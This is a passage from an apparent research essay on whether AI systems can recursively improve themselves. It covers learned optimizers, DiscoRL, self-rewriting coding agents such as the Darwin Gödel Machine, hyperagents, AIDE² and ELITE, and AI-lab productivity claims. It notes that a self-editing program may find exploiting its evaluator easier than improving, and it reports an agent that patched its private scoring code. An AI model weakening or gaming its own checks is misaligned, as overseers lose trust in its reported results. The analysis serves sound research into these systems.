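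The sign trick was already known. Gains over Adam also often shrink in independent tests. In 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared optimizers on language models after tuning each one carefully. The best speed-up over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times for models with 100 million weights to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. The fastest optimizers were human designs such as Muon. Under the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, training that is 1.1 times as efficient would raise a company's research effort by only 5% to 6%.

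### Learned optimizers in 2026

Learned optimizers now take far less compute to train than VeLO did. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, trained one in 4.5 GPU-hours on pictures of 8 × 8 pixels. The optimizer then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a million times larger than the networks used to train it, and did better than AdamW and VeLO.

Part of the improvement came from limiting Celo2 to setting the direction of each change, while people choose the step size. Its developers also varied the practice tasks by randomly rescaling the networks' weights, which lowered the final loss from 4.42 to 3.81 in a test on a small language model. Varied practice can evidently replace some of the scale that VeLO relied on.

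But Celo2 also relies a good deal on human designs. Muon takes a running average of the gradients and orthogonalizes it, which means adjusting it so that changes to a table of weights aren't concentrated in a few directions. Celo2 applies the same step to the output of its small learned network, and uses AdamW for some weights. When Moudgil and colleagues matched every other part of the two methods on a model with 124 million weights, Celo2 ended with a loss of 3.3559 and Muon with 3.3564. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but by the end the learned part gave almost no advantage over a simple running average. Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam.

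*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) introduces ELO, a better way to train such optimizers. ELO first trains a learned optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one, then gradually shifts to rewarding it for reducing the loss. It also restarts many practice runs from a late stage, when errors have had time to build up. With a simple learned optimizer, ELO raised the accuracy of an image transformer from 32% to 75%, slightly above the 74% reached with AdamW.

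With ELO, Celo2 beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They trained the optimizers on only four tiny image tasks, so more training might help.

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports another gain in generalization. Its optimizer was trained on runs of 160 steps and remained stable on language models for 100,000 steps. It also beat Adam on a small image transformer. The compute needed to train a learned optimizer is therefore no longer much of an obstacle. The remaining problem is that the optimizer's advantage tends to disappear on large models, where it would be most useful.

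### DiscoRL and learned objectives

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards instead of right answers, so someone has to decide what it should learn from them. A common choice is to have the agent predict its future reward, then make actions that did better than predicted more likely. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to make much of this decision, and called the resulting learning rule DiscoRL.

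A DiscoRL agent outputs several predictions and a probability for each possible action. Two of the predictions are lists of numbers that the researchers gave no meaning, so the learning rule could determine how to use them. A second network, the meta-network, reads the agent's outputs and rewards over a stretch of play and sets a target for each output. Backpropagation then changes the agent's weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets. The outer loop estimates how much reward the updated agent earns and backpropagates through the agent's recent updates to improve the meta-network.

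DeepMind ran this process on a population of agents playing 57 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, agents trained with the discovered rule averaged 13.86 over the middle half of their results. This was higher than any earlier rule had scored, including the one behind MuZero, a leading DeepMind system. The rule was discovered on these same Atari games, but it also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used to discover it. A version discovered with 103 games and other environments did even better on several unfamiliar tasks.

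DeepMind's DiscoRL is the strongest evidence that an automated outer loop can design a better learning method than the best ones designed by people. The improvement also came from choosing what the agent should predict, which is closer to a new idea than tuning a step size. But people designed the meta-network, picked the environments and defined success as reward. The outer loop also used a human-designed reinforcement-learning method to estimate which changes would raise the reward. DeepMind could in principle have used DiscoRL for that step, but did not do so in the published system.

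### Feedback alignment and other ways to avoid backpropagation

Researchers began looking for replacements for backpropagation partly because it sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried signals forwards, which real synapses don't seem able to do. Suppose a unit feeds the output through a weight of 0.5, and the output's error is 4. Backpropagation assigns the unit an error of 2. Feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues described in *Nature Communications* in 2016, sends the error back through a fixed random number instead. If that number is 0.3, the unit receives an error of 1.2.

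If the random number is negative, the unit at first changes in the wrong direction. The method works anyway, because training gradually brings the forward weights into rough agreement with the random feedback. The method did about as well as backpropagation on handwritten digits.

Feedback alignment did not scale well. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested several biologically inspired methods on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Feedback alignment misclassified about 93% of the test images, while backpropagation misclassified about 71% in the same kind of network. Both error rates are high because the researchers excluded convolutions, which use the same weights at every position in an image and have no obvious counterpart in the brain.

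In 2019, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet by letting the feedback weights learn to match the forward ones. But as the two sets of weights become more alike, the calculation approaches ordinary backpropagation. In 2020, Julien Launay and colleagues instead sent the output's error straight to each layer of a transformer through random weights. Their language model reached a perplexity of about 52, worse than the roughly 30 for backpropagation, even though they still used backpropagation inside each layer.

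Evolution strategies have produced some of the best recent results, because they can adjust a network's weights without a backward sweep. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), by Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues, made this practical for models with billions of weights by using nudges that take little memory to store and little computation to apply. In their tests, the method was competitive with a standard reinforcement-learning method at improving a language model's reasoning. In 2023, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues used a related method to adapt a model with 13 billion weights to new tasks. It came within one percentage point of backpropagation on 7 of 11 tasks, but needed far more steps.

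In both cases, backpropagation had already trained the language model. Starting from random weights is much harder, apparently because random nudges estimate the gradient poorly. By a rough calculation, the average of a million nudges to a model with a billion weights has a correlation of only about 0.03 with the true gradient, whereas backpropagation computes that gradient in one sweep. A pre-trained model is easier to adjust because relatively few directions matter for a new task. Sarkar and colleagues did train a small recurrent language model from scratch, using only whole-number arithmetic. This showed that such training can be stable, but the model was much less capable than a modern transformer.

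People designed all of these methods. They show what can work without backpropagation, but an outer loop did not discover any of them.

### Searches that rediscovered backpropagation

In *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (2021), Louis Kirsch and Jürgen Schmidhuber used an outer loop to search for a learning rule. They replaced every weight in a network with a tiny LSTM. The LSTMs share one set of parameters, which makes up the learning rule, but each has its own memory, which holds part of what the network has learned. They pass messages forwards and backwards, so with suitable parameters they can carry information about errors to earlier layers.

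In one experiment, Kirsch and Schmidhuber trained the shared parameters to imitate backpropagation, so the network could learn just by running, without a separate program to compute gradients. In another, they used evolution strategies to find a learning rule from scratch. The rule learned new sets of small images faster from the first examples than ordinary gradient descent did, even on kinds of images absent from its training. It seemed to work by quickly associating inputs with labels. This rule differs from backpropagation, but the tests were small, and training a large model requires more than rapid learning from a few examples.

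AutoML-Zero, by Esteban Real, Chen Liang and colleagues at Google (2020), assumed even less. Each candidate program had three parts, for setting up its memory, making a prediction and learning from the right answer. All three started empty, and an evolutionary search filled them with basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers and multiplying tables of numbers. None of the operations computed a gradient.

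On simple tasks of telling two kinds of images apart, the search first found linear models. Later it found a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, then added refinements that researchers already knew, such as averaging the weights over time. The best program classified 84.1% of test images correctly, compared with 82.2% for a simple hand-designed two-layer network.

The result is good evidence that small, separately tested changes can reach an important idea. But backpropagation through two layers takes only a few lines of code, and even for very easy tasks, Real and colleagues found that as few as one program in 10^12 was any good. A method better than backpropagation might be much longer, and its advantage might appear only in networks that require too much computation for a search to test millions of times.

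The learned way of learning that people use most is in-context learning, in which a large language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This ability emerged when backpropagation trained the model to predict text, without anyone searching for the procedure or writing it. In-context learning needs far fewer examples than training does, but what the model learns is lost with the prompt unless someone stores it, so it has supplemented backpropagation rather than replaced it.

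### Has a learned rule improved itself?

In all of these projects, people wrote the outer loop, and it stayed fixed while the rule improved.

| System | What the outer loop changed | How the inner loop finds the direction for each weight | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | Optimizer | Backpropagation | Evolution strategies and Adam |
| Lion | Optimizer | Backpropagation | Evolutionary search over programs |
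| Celo2 with ELO | Optimizer | Backpropagation | Evolution strategies and AdamW |
| DiscoRL | Targets for the agent | Backpropagation | Backpropagation and a standard reinforcement-learning method |
| Kirsch and Schmidhuber's rule from scratch | Whole learning rule | Messages between tiny LSTMs | Evolution strategies |
| AutoML-Zero | Whole learning program | Whatever the program computes | Evolutionary search over programs |

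VeLO's outer loop was not fully automatic. Metz and colleagues monitored it and changed the settings as it ran. When VeLO began to fail on some test tasks, they went back to an earlier version and doubled the number of practice tasks per step.

Metz and colleagues also made the most direct attempt at a learning rule that improves itself. They included training small learned optimizers among VeLO's practice tasks because they hoped it could later train its own successor. VeLO often matched or beat Adam on simple versions of this task. They then had it train a new optimizer of the same design on a small set of tasks. Training diverged until they quadrupled the number of tasks per step, and even then VeLO did worse than well-tuned Adam.

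For the full-scale test, Metz and colleagues replaced Adam with VeLO in the outer loop and used about 4,000 machines to retrain VeLO's own design. The loss fell at first, but training diverged after about 500 steps. At the same scale, VeLO did steadily improve an older, simpler learned optimizer. They concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach". The later optimizers are more stable, but ELO still used AdamW in its outer loop.

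Suppose a future optimizer succeeds where VeLO failed and trains a successor in half the steps. The successor might halve the number again, but such gains can't continue for long, because training must still process enough examples to learn what they contain. The loop would also improve only one skill, turning gradients into weight changes. People would still choose the practice tasks, the rule's design and what counts as success. In Chalmers's terms, it could be an uninteresting explosion, unless the same system also learned to make those choices.

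## Do programs that rewrite their own code keep improving?

Editing its own harness is easier for a program than retraining its own design was for VeLO, because the program can use a change without training a new network. Since 2023, researchers have built several such programs around language models, and most of them got better at their tasks. It is harder to establish whether they also get better at improving themselves, which an intelligence explosion requires.

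### What a Gödel machine has to prove

Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine needs a proof before each rewrite of its code. One part of the program searches for proofs while the rest does the machine's ordinary work. The search starts from axioms about the hardware, the machine's code, its surroundings and its goal, such as collecting as much reward as possible in its remaining lifetime. The machine may change any part of its software, including the proof search.

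The proof must show that switching now has a higher expected value than continuing to search. Suppose switching to rewrite A is worth 110 units of reward, counting everything the new program would do afterwards. If more searching would find a rewrite worth 130 but reduce the reward by 5 units, waiting is worth 125, so the machine should not switch to A. If it would reduce the reward by 25 units, waiting is worth only 105, and the machine should switch.

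Schmidhuber's theorem guarantees that every switch the machine makes is optimal in this sense, as long as its axioms are consistent. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, give a stronger summary of the result, that such a program will find a globally optimal solution. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will find a rewrite in a reasonable time, or at all. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may have to pass up some useful changes. The axioms must also describe the world correctly, or a valid proof can lead to a harmful change.

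The need for proof is an even bigger obstacle for an agent built around a language model. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that the agent will fix more bugs if its prompt includes the last error message. The proof would need a mathematical description of how a model with billions of weights responds to the longer prompt, and of the bugs the agent will meet. Nobody can write either description, but the programmer can easily test the new prompt on fifty bugs. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues note in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) that the Gödel machine's practical successors have replaced proof with evaluation for this reason.

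Testing gives a much weaker guarantee. If an agent fixes about half of the bugs it meets, its score on a test of 50 bugs has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The difference between two such agents' scores has a standard error of about 10 points, if their results are independent. Reliably detecting a true gain of 3 points would take more than 2,000 bugs per agent. A program that keeps whatever scores better will therefore keep some useless changes and discard some good ones.

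### Weaker and stronger models in STOP

In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer), an early attempt to run such a loop with language models. It starts with a short program called an improver, which takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. Since the improver is a program, it can also take its own code as input. Each version of the improver is then scored by the average score of the programs it returns, and the best version runs the next round.

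The improvers that STOP produced used several known search strategies. Fu and colleagues mention genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which accepts some worse versions early in a search to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

The results depended heavily on the model. Using the same procedure, the improver's average performance on new examples of its main test problem rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 apparently made too many harmful changes for the scoring to catch, and each faulty improver then wrote the next one.

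This is some of the best evidence for the threshold claim, that a system needs a certain level of understanding before editing itself does more good than harm. It also fits what happened with EURISKO, whose edits to its own control code always caused bugs. But being above the threshold didn't lead to runaway improvement for GPT-4. Zelikman and colleagues ran only a few rounds, and they said the process was not full recursive self-improvement because the language model never changed.

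### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

STOP's main loop passed on one improver at a time, so a bad version could spoil every version after it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of agents instead. It begins with a simple coding agent that can edit files and run commands. In each round, DGM picks a parent agent from the archive, and the parent edits a copy of its own code. DGM then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works, even if it scores worse than its parent.

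The choice of parent balances good scores against neglected possibilities. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a successor to the DGM, use a similar rule, which gives each agent this weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(score − m))) × 1/(1 + number of working offspring)

The term m is the average score of the three best agents. Suppose m is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 and already has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores only 0.3 but has no offspring gets 0.12. The weaker agent is then slightly more likely to be the next parent, so the search can get past a drop in score, as it could with the archive in the example of the three switches.

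The DGM raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. On Polyglot, a set of 225 exercises in six programming languages, it went from 14.2% to 30.7% after 80 rounds. Its developers also tested two other versions, one in which the first agent made all the changes and one with no archive. Both ended with worse agents than the full system, so the self-editing and the archive each seem to have contributed.

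The search tested new agents on only 50 of the Polyglot exercises, where the score rose by 24 points, from 14% to 38%. On the full set, most of which the search had never used, the score rose by 16.5 points, so about two-thirds of the improvement carried over to other exercises of the same kind.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

The DGM can't edit one of its parts, a procedure written by its developers that analyzes an agent's failures and code, then writes an instruction about what to improve next. The agent carries out this instruction. As the agent gets better at programming, it should also get better at carrying out such instructions, but only because the tasks and the self-editing both involve programming. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that learned to write better poetry would not become better at editing its code as a result.

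Their alternative, which they call a hyperagent, combines two agents in one program. The task agent does the work that earns the score, and the meta agent rewrites the program. The meta agent can edit any of the code, including its own. At first, its only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase.

On Polyglot, this freedom brought no clear advantage. The hyperagents went from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full set, a gain similar to the DGM's. The differences were larger on two tasks outside ordinary programming: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. In the robot task, the agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, but were tested on writing rewards for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives the median score on test tasks over five runs.

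| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent making every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The hyperagents did significantly better than the versions without an archive or with a fixed meta agent. They also scored higher than the DGM that people had adapted, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the hyperagents may only have matched it, though without needing people to adapt them.

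The zeros in the first column exaggerate the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format. An agent that guessed at random in the right format would score about 0.5, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning how to submit an answer.

To test whether skill at improving carries over, Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from these runs to a new task, grading solutions to math olympiad problems. They kept each meta agent fixed and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better task agent. The original meta agent made a median gain of 0.0, while the ones that had improved themselves on papers and robots gained 0.630. Moving only the improved meta agent gave almost the same gain, 0.620, but moving only the task agent gave 0.100.

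Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the part of the program that makes improvements. The improved meta agents had added a memory for plans and explanations, and code to track scores across versions. One memory entry recorded that an earlier correction had gone too far and made the agent accept almost every paper. Notes like this are useful in any field, and they address a weakness that Pelleriti and colleagues found in simpler systems, which kept restoring lines of code they had deleted.

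This is better evidence of recursive self-improvement than a rising benchmark score. The problem with formats still applies, because the first mathematics grader also scored zero due to its output format. A meta agent that has learned to read error reports and fix the output can gain a lot from one correction without being much better at finding later improvements.

A longer experiment supports this more modest reading. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached a median of 0.640 on mathematics grading, compared with 0.610 for those starting fresh, but the difference was not significant. Earlier self-improvement seems to have given the agents a head start, but there is no good evidence that it raised the level they eventually reached. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

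### AIDE²: seven accepted rewrites in eight days

The company Weco AI tried the approach on an agent that does AI research. In its system, AIDE², an inner loop runs the research agent to improve the code for a task, and an outer loop rewrites the agent itself. The tasks come from three areas: training machine-learning models, finding good algorithms for programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other AI agents.

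For each task, the research agent gets a fixed budget that covers its language model and running its code. It tries different solutions, sees a public score for each, and submits one. The outer loop then scores that solution on private data, and the agent's grade is its average private score over all the tasks. A rewrite replaces the current agent only if it gets a higher grade. The fixed budget keeps an agent from winning by spending more, and the private data make it harder to win by fitting the visible examples. Of the rejected rewrites that received a grade, about a quarter had beaten the current agent on the public scores.

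In its main run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had spent two years developing, got 0.749 on the same tasks. AIDE² had started from a simplified version of an older Weco agent, so about 60% of its gain was catching up with what people had already achieved. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

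The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress on its own. If 100 equally good agents got slightly different grades by chance, the second would have a one-in-two chance of setting a new record, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. These chances add up to about 4.2 new records after the first agent, close to the average of 4.3 accepted rewrites across the three runs. The real agents were not equally good, and some proposals crashed and got no grade, but a similar series of records would appear even without any real improvement.

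Tests on other tasks are therefore essential, and Srikanth and colleagues ran four. ALE-Bench uses difficult optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses tasks based on real research code. In the fourth test, the agents had to improve a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem that the run did not include. Higher scores are better in every column.

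| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| After step 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| After step 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

The final agent outperforms the simple agent that AIDE² started from, including on unfamiliar work, but its advantage over the human-built agent is less clear. It is far ahead of the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent did no better than the starting agent on that benchmark. Its lead on MLE-Bench is about one standard error, and its lead on FML-Bench is much smaller than that. The weather test has only one task, with three runs per agent, and the human-built agent's results varied widely between runs.

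The comparison between steps 47 and 85 is more relevant to whether such programs keep improving. The last two accepted rewrites raised the score on ALE-Bench but barely changed the scores on FML-Bench and the weather task, and the score on MLE-Bench fell slightly. Most of the improvement that carried over to other tasks had come in the first half of the run.

### What the rewrites changed

The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far, so nearly all its attempts descended from a single draft. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and favours those that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Every five steps, it also works on the best solution found by any strategy using a different strategy, so it has an alternative when one approach stops producing gains.

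The final agent also uses much shorter prompts, because it includes a brief summary of earlier attempts instead of all their code and output, as the starting agent did. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more attempts. When at least 15% of recent attempts have crashed, the agent adds up to three recurring error messages to the prompt.

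These are sensible changes that an experienced engineer might make, and Weco's engineers had already shortened the prompts of the human-built agent, though not by as much. The rejected proposals were also mostly versions of textbook methods, such as separate populations that exchange solutions, majority votes, and rules for when to start again. As with ASI-ARCH's network designs, the hard part was finding out which known ideas work well together.

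At least one addition to the final agent, a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution that scored high by luck, had no effect because the way it calculates the penalty never changes the order of the solutions. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it had not changed any choices. They say it is unclear which parts of the final agent produce its gains and which are leftovers from earlier steps.

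Another change repaired the evaluation. On one task, the private scoring program marked every test case as failed if any one failed, and the final agent's code includes a small patch that prevents this. Some of the rise in the agent's grade may therefore have come from scoring that task properly, but this can't explain the gains on the four outside benchmarks.

Some of the gains persisted when Srikanth and colleagues swapped the language model. With four times the usual budget, the final agent running on Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench, while the starting agent scored 1,796 with Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Fable 5. In this case, a better harness raised the score more than a better model did, although 48 of the starting agent's runs in these tests ended early because their prompts grew too long. On MLE-Bench, the new harness did not measurably improve Fable 5's results.

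### Did the improved agent become a better improver?

The human-built agent proposed all 99 rewrites in the main run. Each accepted version became the program that the next round edited, and Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement. But the improved versions didn't propose any rewrites, so improving them did not improve the agent making the changes. The run therefore doesn't show whether a better agent would make better improvements.

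They tested this separately, in what they call an ignition test. The agent from step 47 led the outer loop in three new runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent led it in three other runs. All six runs started by editing the same step-47 agent, so the two groups differed only in which agent proposed the changes.

The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The discovered agent reached its final level after about 20 steps on average, and the human-built agent after about 40. That difference, if real, would be a large gain in the speed of improvement. But Srikanth and colleagues treat the result as inconclusive because there were only three runs of each agent and the runs varied widely. They say a proper answer would need many more runs and would be too expensive.

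Even if the discovered agent was faster, both groups ended near the 0.778 that the main run had reached. This suggests that they were approaching a limit set by the tasks or the language model, which a better improver may only reach sooner. In the growth equation, p = 0 when an agent improves without speeding up the next improvement, and six runs are too few to determine whether p was above 0.

### Can a program choose its changes without task scores?

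The ignition test was expensive because every proposed agent had to complete a full set of tasks. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, writing a change to a coding agent cost about $0.12, while testing the result on 50 Polyglot exercises cost $6.00. Writing the change was therefore only about 2% of the total. They cite costs of more than $22,000 for this kind of search on SWE-bench.

Their system, SIFT, uses a language model to screen new agents cheaply before running real tests. The model compares a new agent's code with that of up to ten strong earlier agents, at about $0.04 per comparison, and picks the one that looks better in each pair. SIFT then uses the wins and losses to calculate a strength for each agent. An agent with a strength of 3 should win 75% of its comparisons with an agent whose strength is 1. SIFT tests the strongest candidates first, and the search can build on them while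 they wait.

Starting from the DGM's first agent, SIFT reached 35.1% on Polyglot after 30 changes, while the DGM reached 30.7% after 80. Three repeats ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. The two systems used different models to write the changes, so the better judging may not explain all of the difference. SIFT still relies on task scores to choose parents and identify the best agent.

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed task scores from the self-improvement loop. In each generation of their system, ELITE, a language model reads the current agent's code, suggests seven improvements, and applies each one to a separate copy of the agent. The model then compares the results, works out which changes fit together, and writes a new agent that combines them. For example, one version could read very long outputs but didn't report whether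 a command had failed, while another reported failures but stalled on long outputs. The combined agent could read long outputs and report failures.

The new agent replaces its parent if it passes automatic checks that it runs and follows the required formats. These checks don't measure how well it solves problems. The researchers tested the agents on programming tasks only after the search finished. They compared ELITE with the DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which rates an agent partly by the success of its descendants. All three started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are averages of three runs.

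| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time for the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours |

The DGM and HGM used the 60 tasks in the first column to guide their searches. They gained more than 26 points on those tasks but almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. ELITE gained nearly as much on the 60 tasks without using their scores, and it improved on the other benchmarks too. On this evidence, repeated selection on a small set of tasks can produce an agent that improves on those tasks but on little else. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, some of the DGM's and HGM's gains carried over to the other two benchmarks, though ELITE still had the highest average.

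ELITE depends more on evaluation than the paper's title suggests. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, the average score over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, well below the starting agent's 62.7%. The model's own judgement was evidently not enough to keep out broken changes. In another variant, a language model picked the best of the seven versions by comparing them in pairs, as SIFT does. The version it picked scored 85.0% on the first benchmark but only 46.0% on Polyglot, although this was a single run.

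In the run that the researchers examined most closely, most of ELITE's improvement came from the first accepted update, which raised the number of solved tasks from 36 to 49 out of 60. The next four updates together added only three more. Six of the seven versions in that first successful generation solved at least 46 tasks, so the starting agent seems to have had weaknesses that many different changes could fix.

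A run with a better starting agent and a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, improved more evenly. The agent solved 43 of the 60 tasks at the start, 44 after the first accepted update, 48 after the third and 50 after the sixth, so early gains are not always the largest. But both runs lasted only ten generations, and an agent that already solves 50 of 60 tasks has little room to raise its score. If the score levels off, the agent may be running out of useful changes, or the test may have too few unsolved tasks left to measure further improvement.

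### What the programs could not change

Every working system had parts of the loop that the program could not change. The table includes the Gödel machine for comparison, although it is only a design.

| System | What it could change | What decided which changes to use | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All of its software | A proof that the change is useful | No part of the software |
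| STOP | The improver program | Average score of the programs it improved | Model weights, problems, scoring |
| DGM | The coding agent's code | Task scores, with an archive of working agents | Model weights, tasks, scoring, choice of parents, the step that wrote instructions |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including its improvement procedure | Task scores, with an archive of working agents | Model weights, tasks, scoring, choice of parents in the main experiments |
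| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Average private score | Model weights, tasks, the outer-loop agent and its rule for accepting changes |
| ELITE | The coding agent's code | A model's judgement and automatic checks | Model weights, checks, the procedure for combining changes |

Zhang and colleagues also report early experiments in which hyperagents could edit the rule for choosing parents. They kept this rule fixed in their main experiments to measure the effect of the other changes, and because a fixed outer process is safer and more stable. The evaluator needs particular care, because weakening or exploiting the test may be easier for a program than improving.

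A fixed set of tasks limits how long a program can keep improving, because the program eventually solves most of them. People then have to supply harder ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems could generate new tasks as their abilities grow, but such a system would also need a reliable way to check its answers.

The fixed weights are probably the most important restriction. A new harness can help a model keep a record of its mistakes, divide up a problem or try more solutions for the same money. It doesn't add to what the model has learned, except by putting new information in its prompt. The AIDE² results show that a better harness can improve performance a lot, but that the gain can disappear on some tasks when the harness is used with a stronger model.

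A program could get around this restriction by editing the code that trains its next model, as AlphaEvolve did on a small scale when it sped up part of Gemini's training. But AIDE² could test 99 rewrites in eight days only because each one could run immediately. If each had needed a three-month training run, testing them one after another would have taken almost 25 years. A company would therefore have to judge most changes to its training code from much smaller and less reliable runs.

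## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

A company can benefit from using AI in its AI research long before AI can do all of that research itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much their AI systems help with research. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal records to find out whether the company's models are improving faster.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

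According to Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code on average as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic also says, according to Tom's Hardware, that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its software, and that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier.

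In another of Anthropic's tests, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This doesn't necessarily let Anthropic train models 52 times as fast, because the test code was very inefficient to begin with, and engineers are unlikely to have left the code for the company's largest training runs in that state. For comparison, AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

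In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI R&D that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

OpenAI set out to build an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached this goal, though people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI's next aim is an AI researcher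 that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

All of these figures come from companies with commercial reasons to look advanced. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited Anthropic's June figures, which the company published days after it filed to go public.

The share of work that AI does also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If Claude leads a project that a person would have finished just as quickly, the company's progress stays the same. Progress may speed up when Claude leads a project that nobody had time for, but only by as much as that project contributes.

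### From more code to faster progress

Suppose a researcher needs two days to code an idea, one day to plan the test and interpret the result, and two days to run the experiment. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the whole cycle takes 3.25 days instead of 5, so it is about 1.5 times as fast.

The researcher could also use the time saved to test more ideas in parallel. One Anthropic employee told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. This helps if the company has enough chips to run the extra experiments and the extra ideas are nearly as good as the ones people would have tried anyway.

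Kwa (2026) estimated how much more research Anthropic gets from its eightfold increase in code. Assuming that each line is as useful and compact as code from before 2025, he found that a researcher's total output more than doubled in every economic model he used. This is plausible. For example, if 1% more code brings a third of 1% more research, then eight times as much code brings twice as much research.

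The result depends heavily on the assumption about code quality. If AI systems write twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful increase is only fourfold, and research output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his modeling assumptions and conclusion. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Surveys have a similar weakness. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR measured value. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have considered too minor to do.

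Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain in productivity is hard to interpret for the same reason. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests one clear meaning, which is that AI is as useful to the company as having all its technical employees work four hours for every hour they work now, including time spent thinking and in meetings. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

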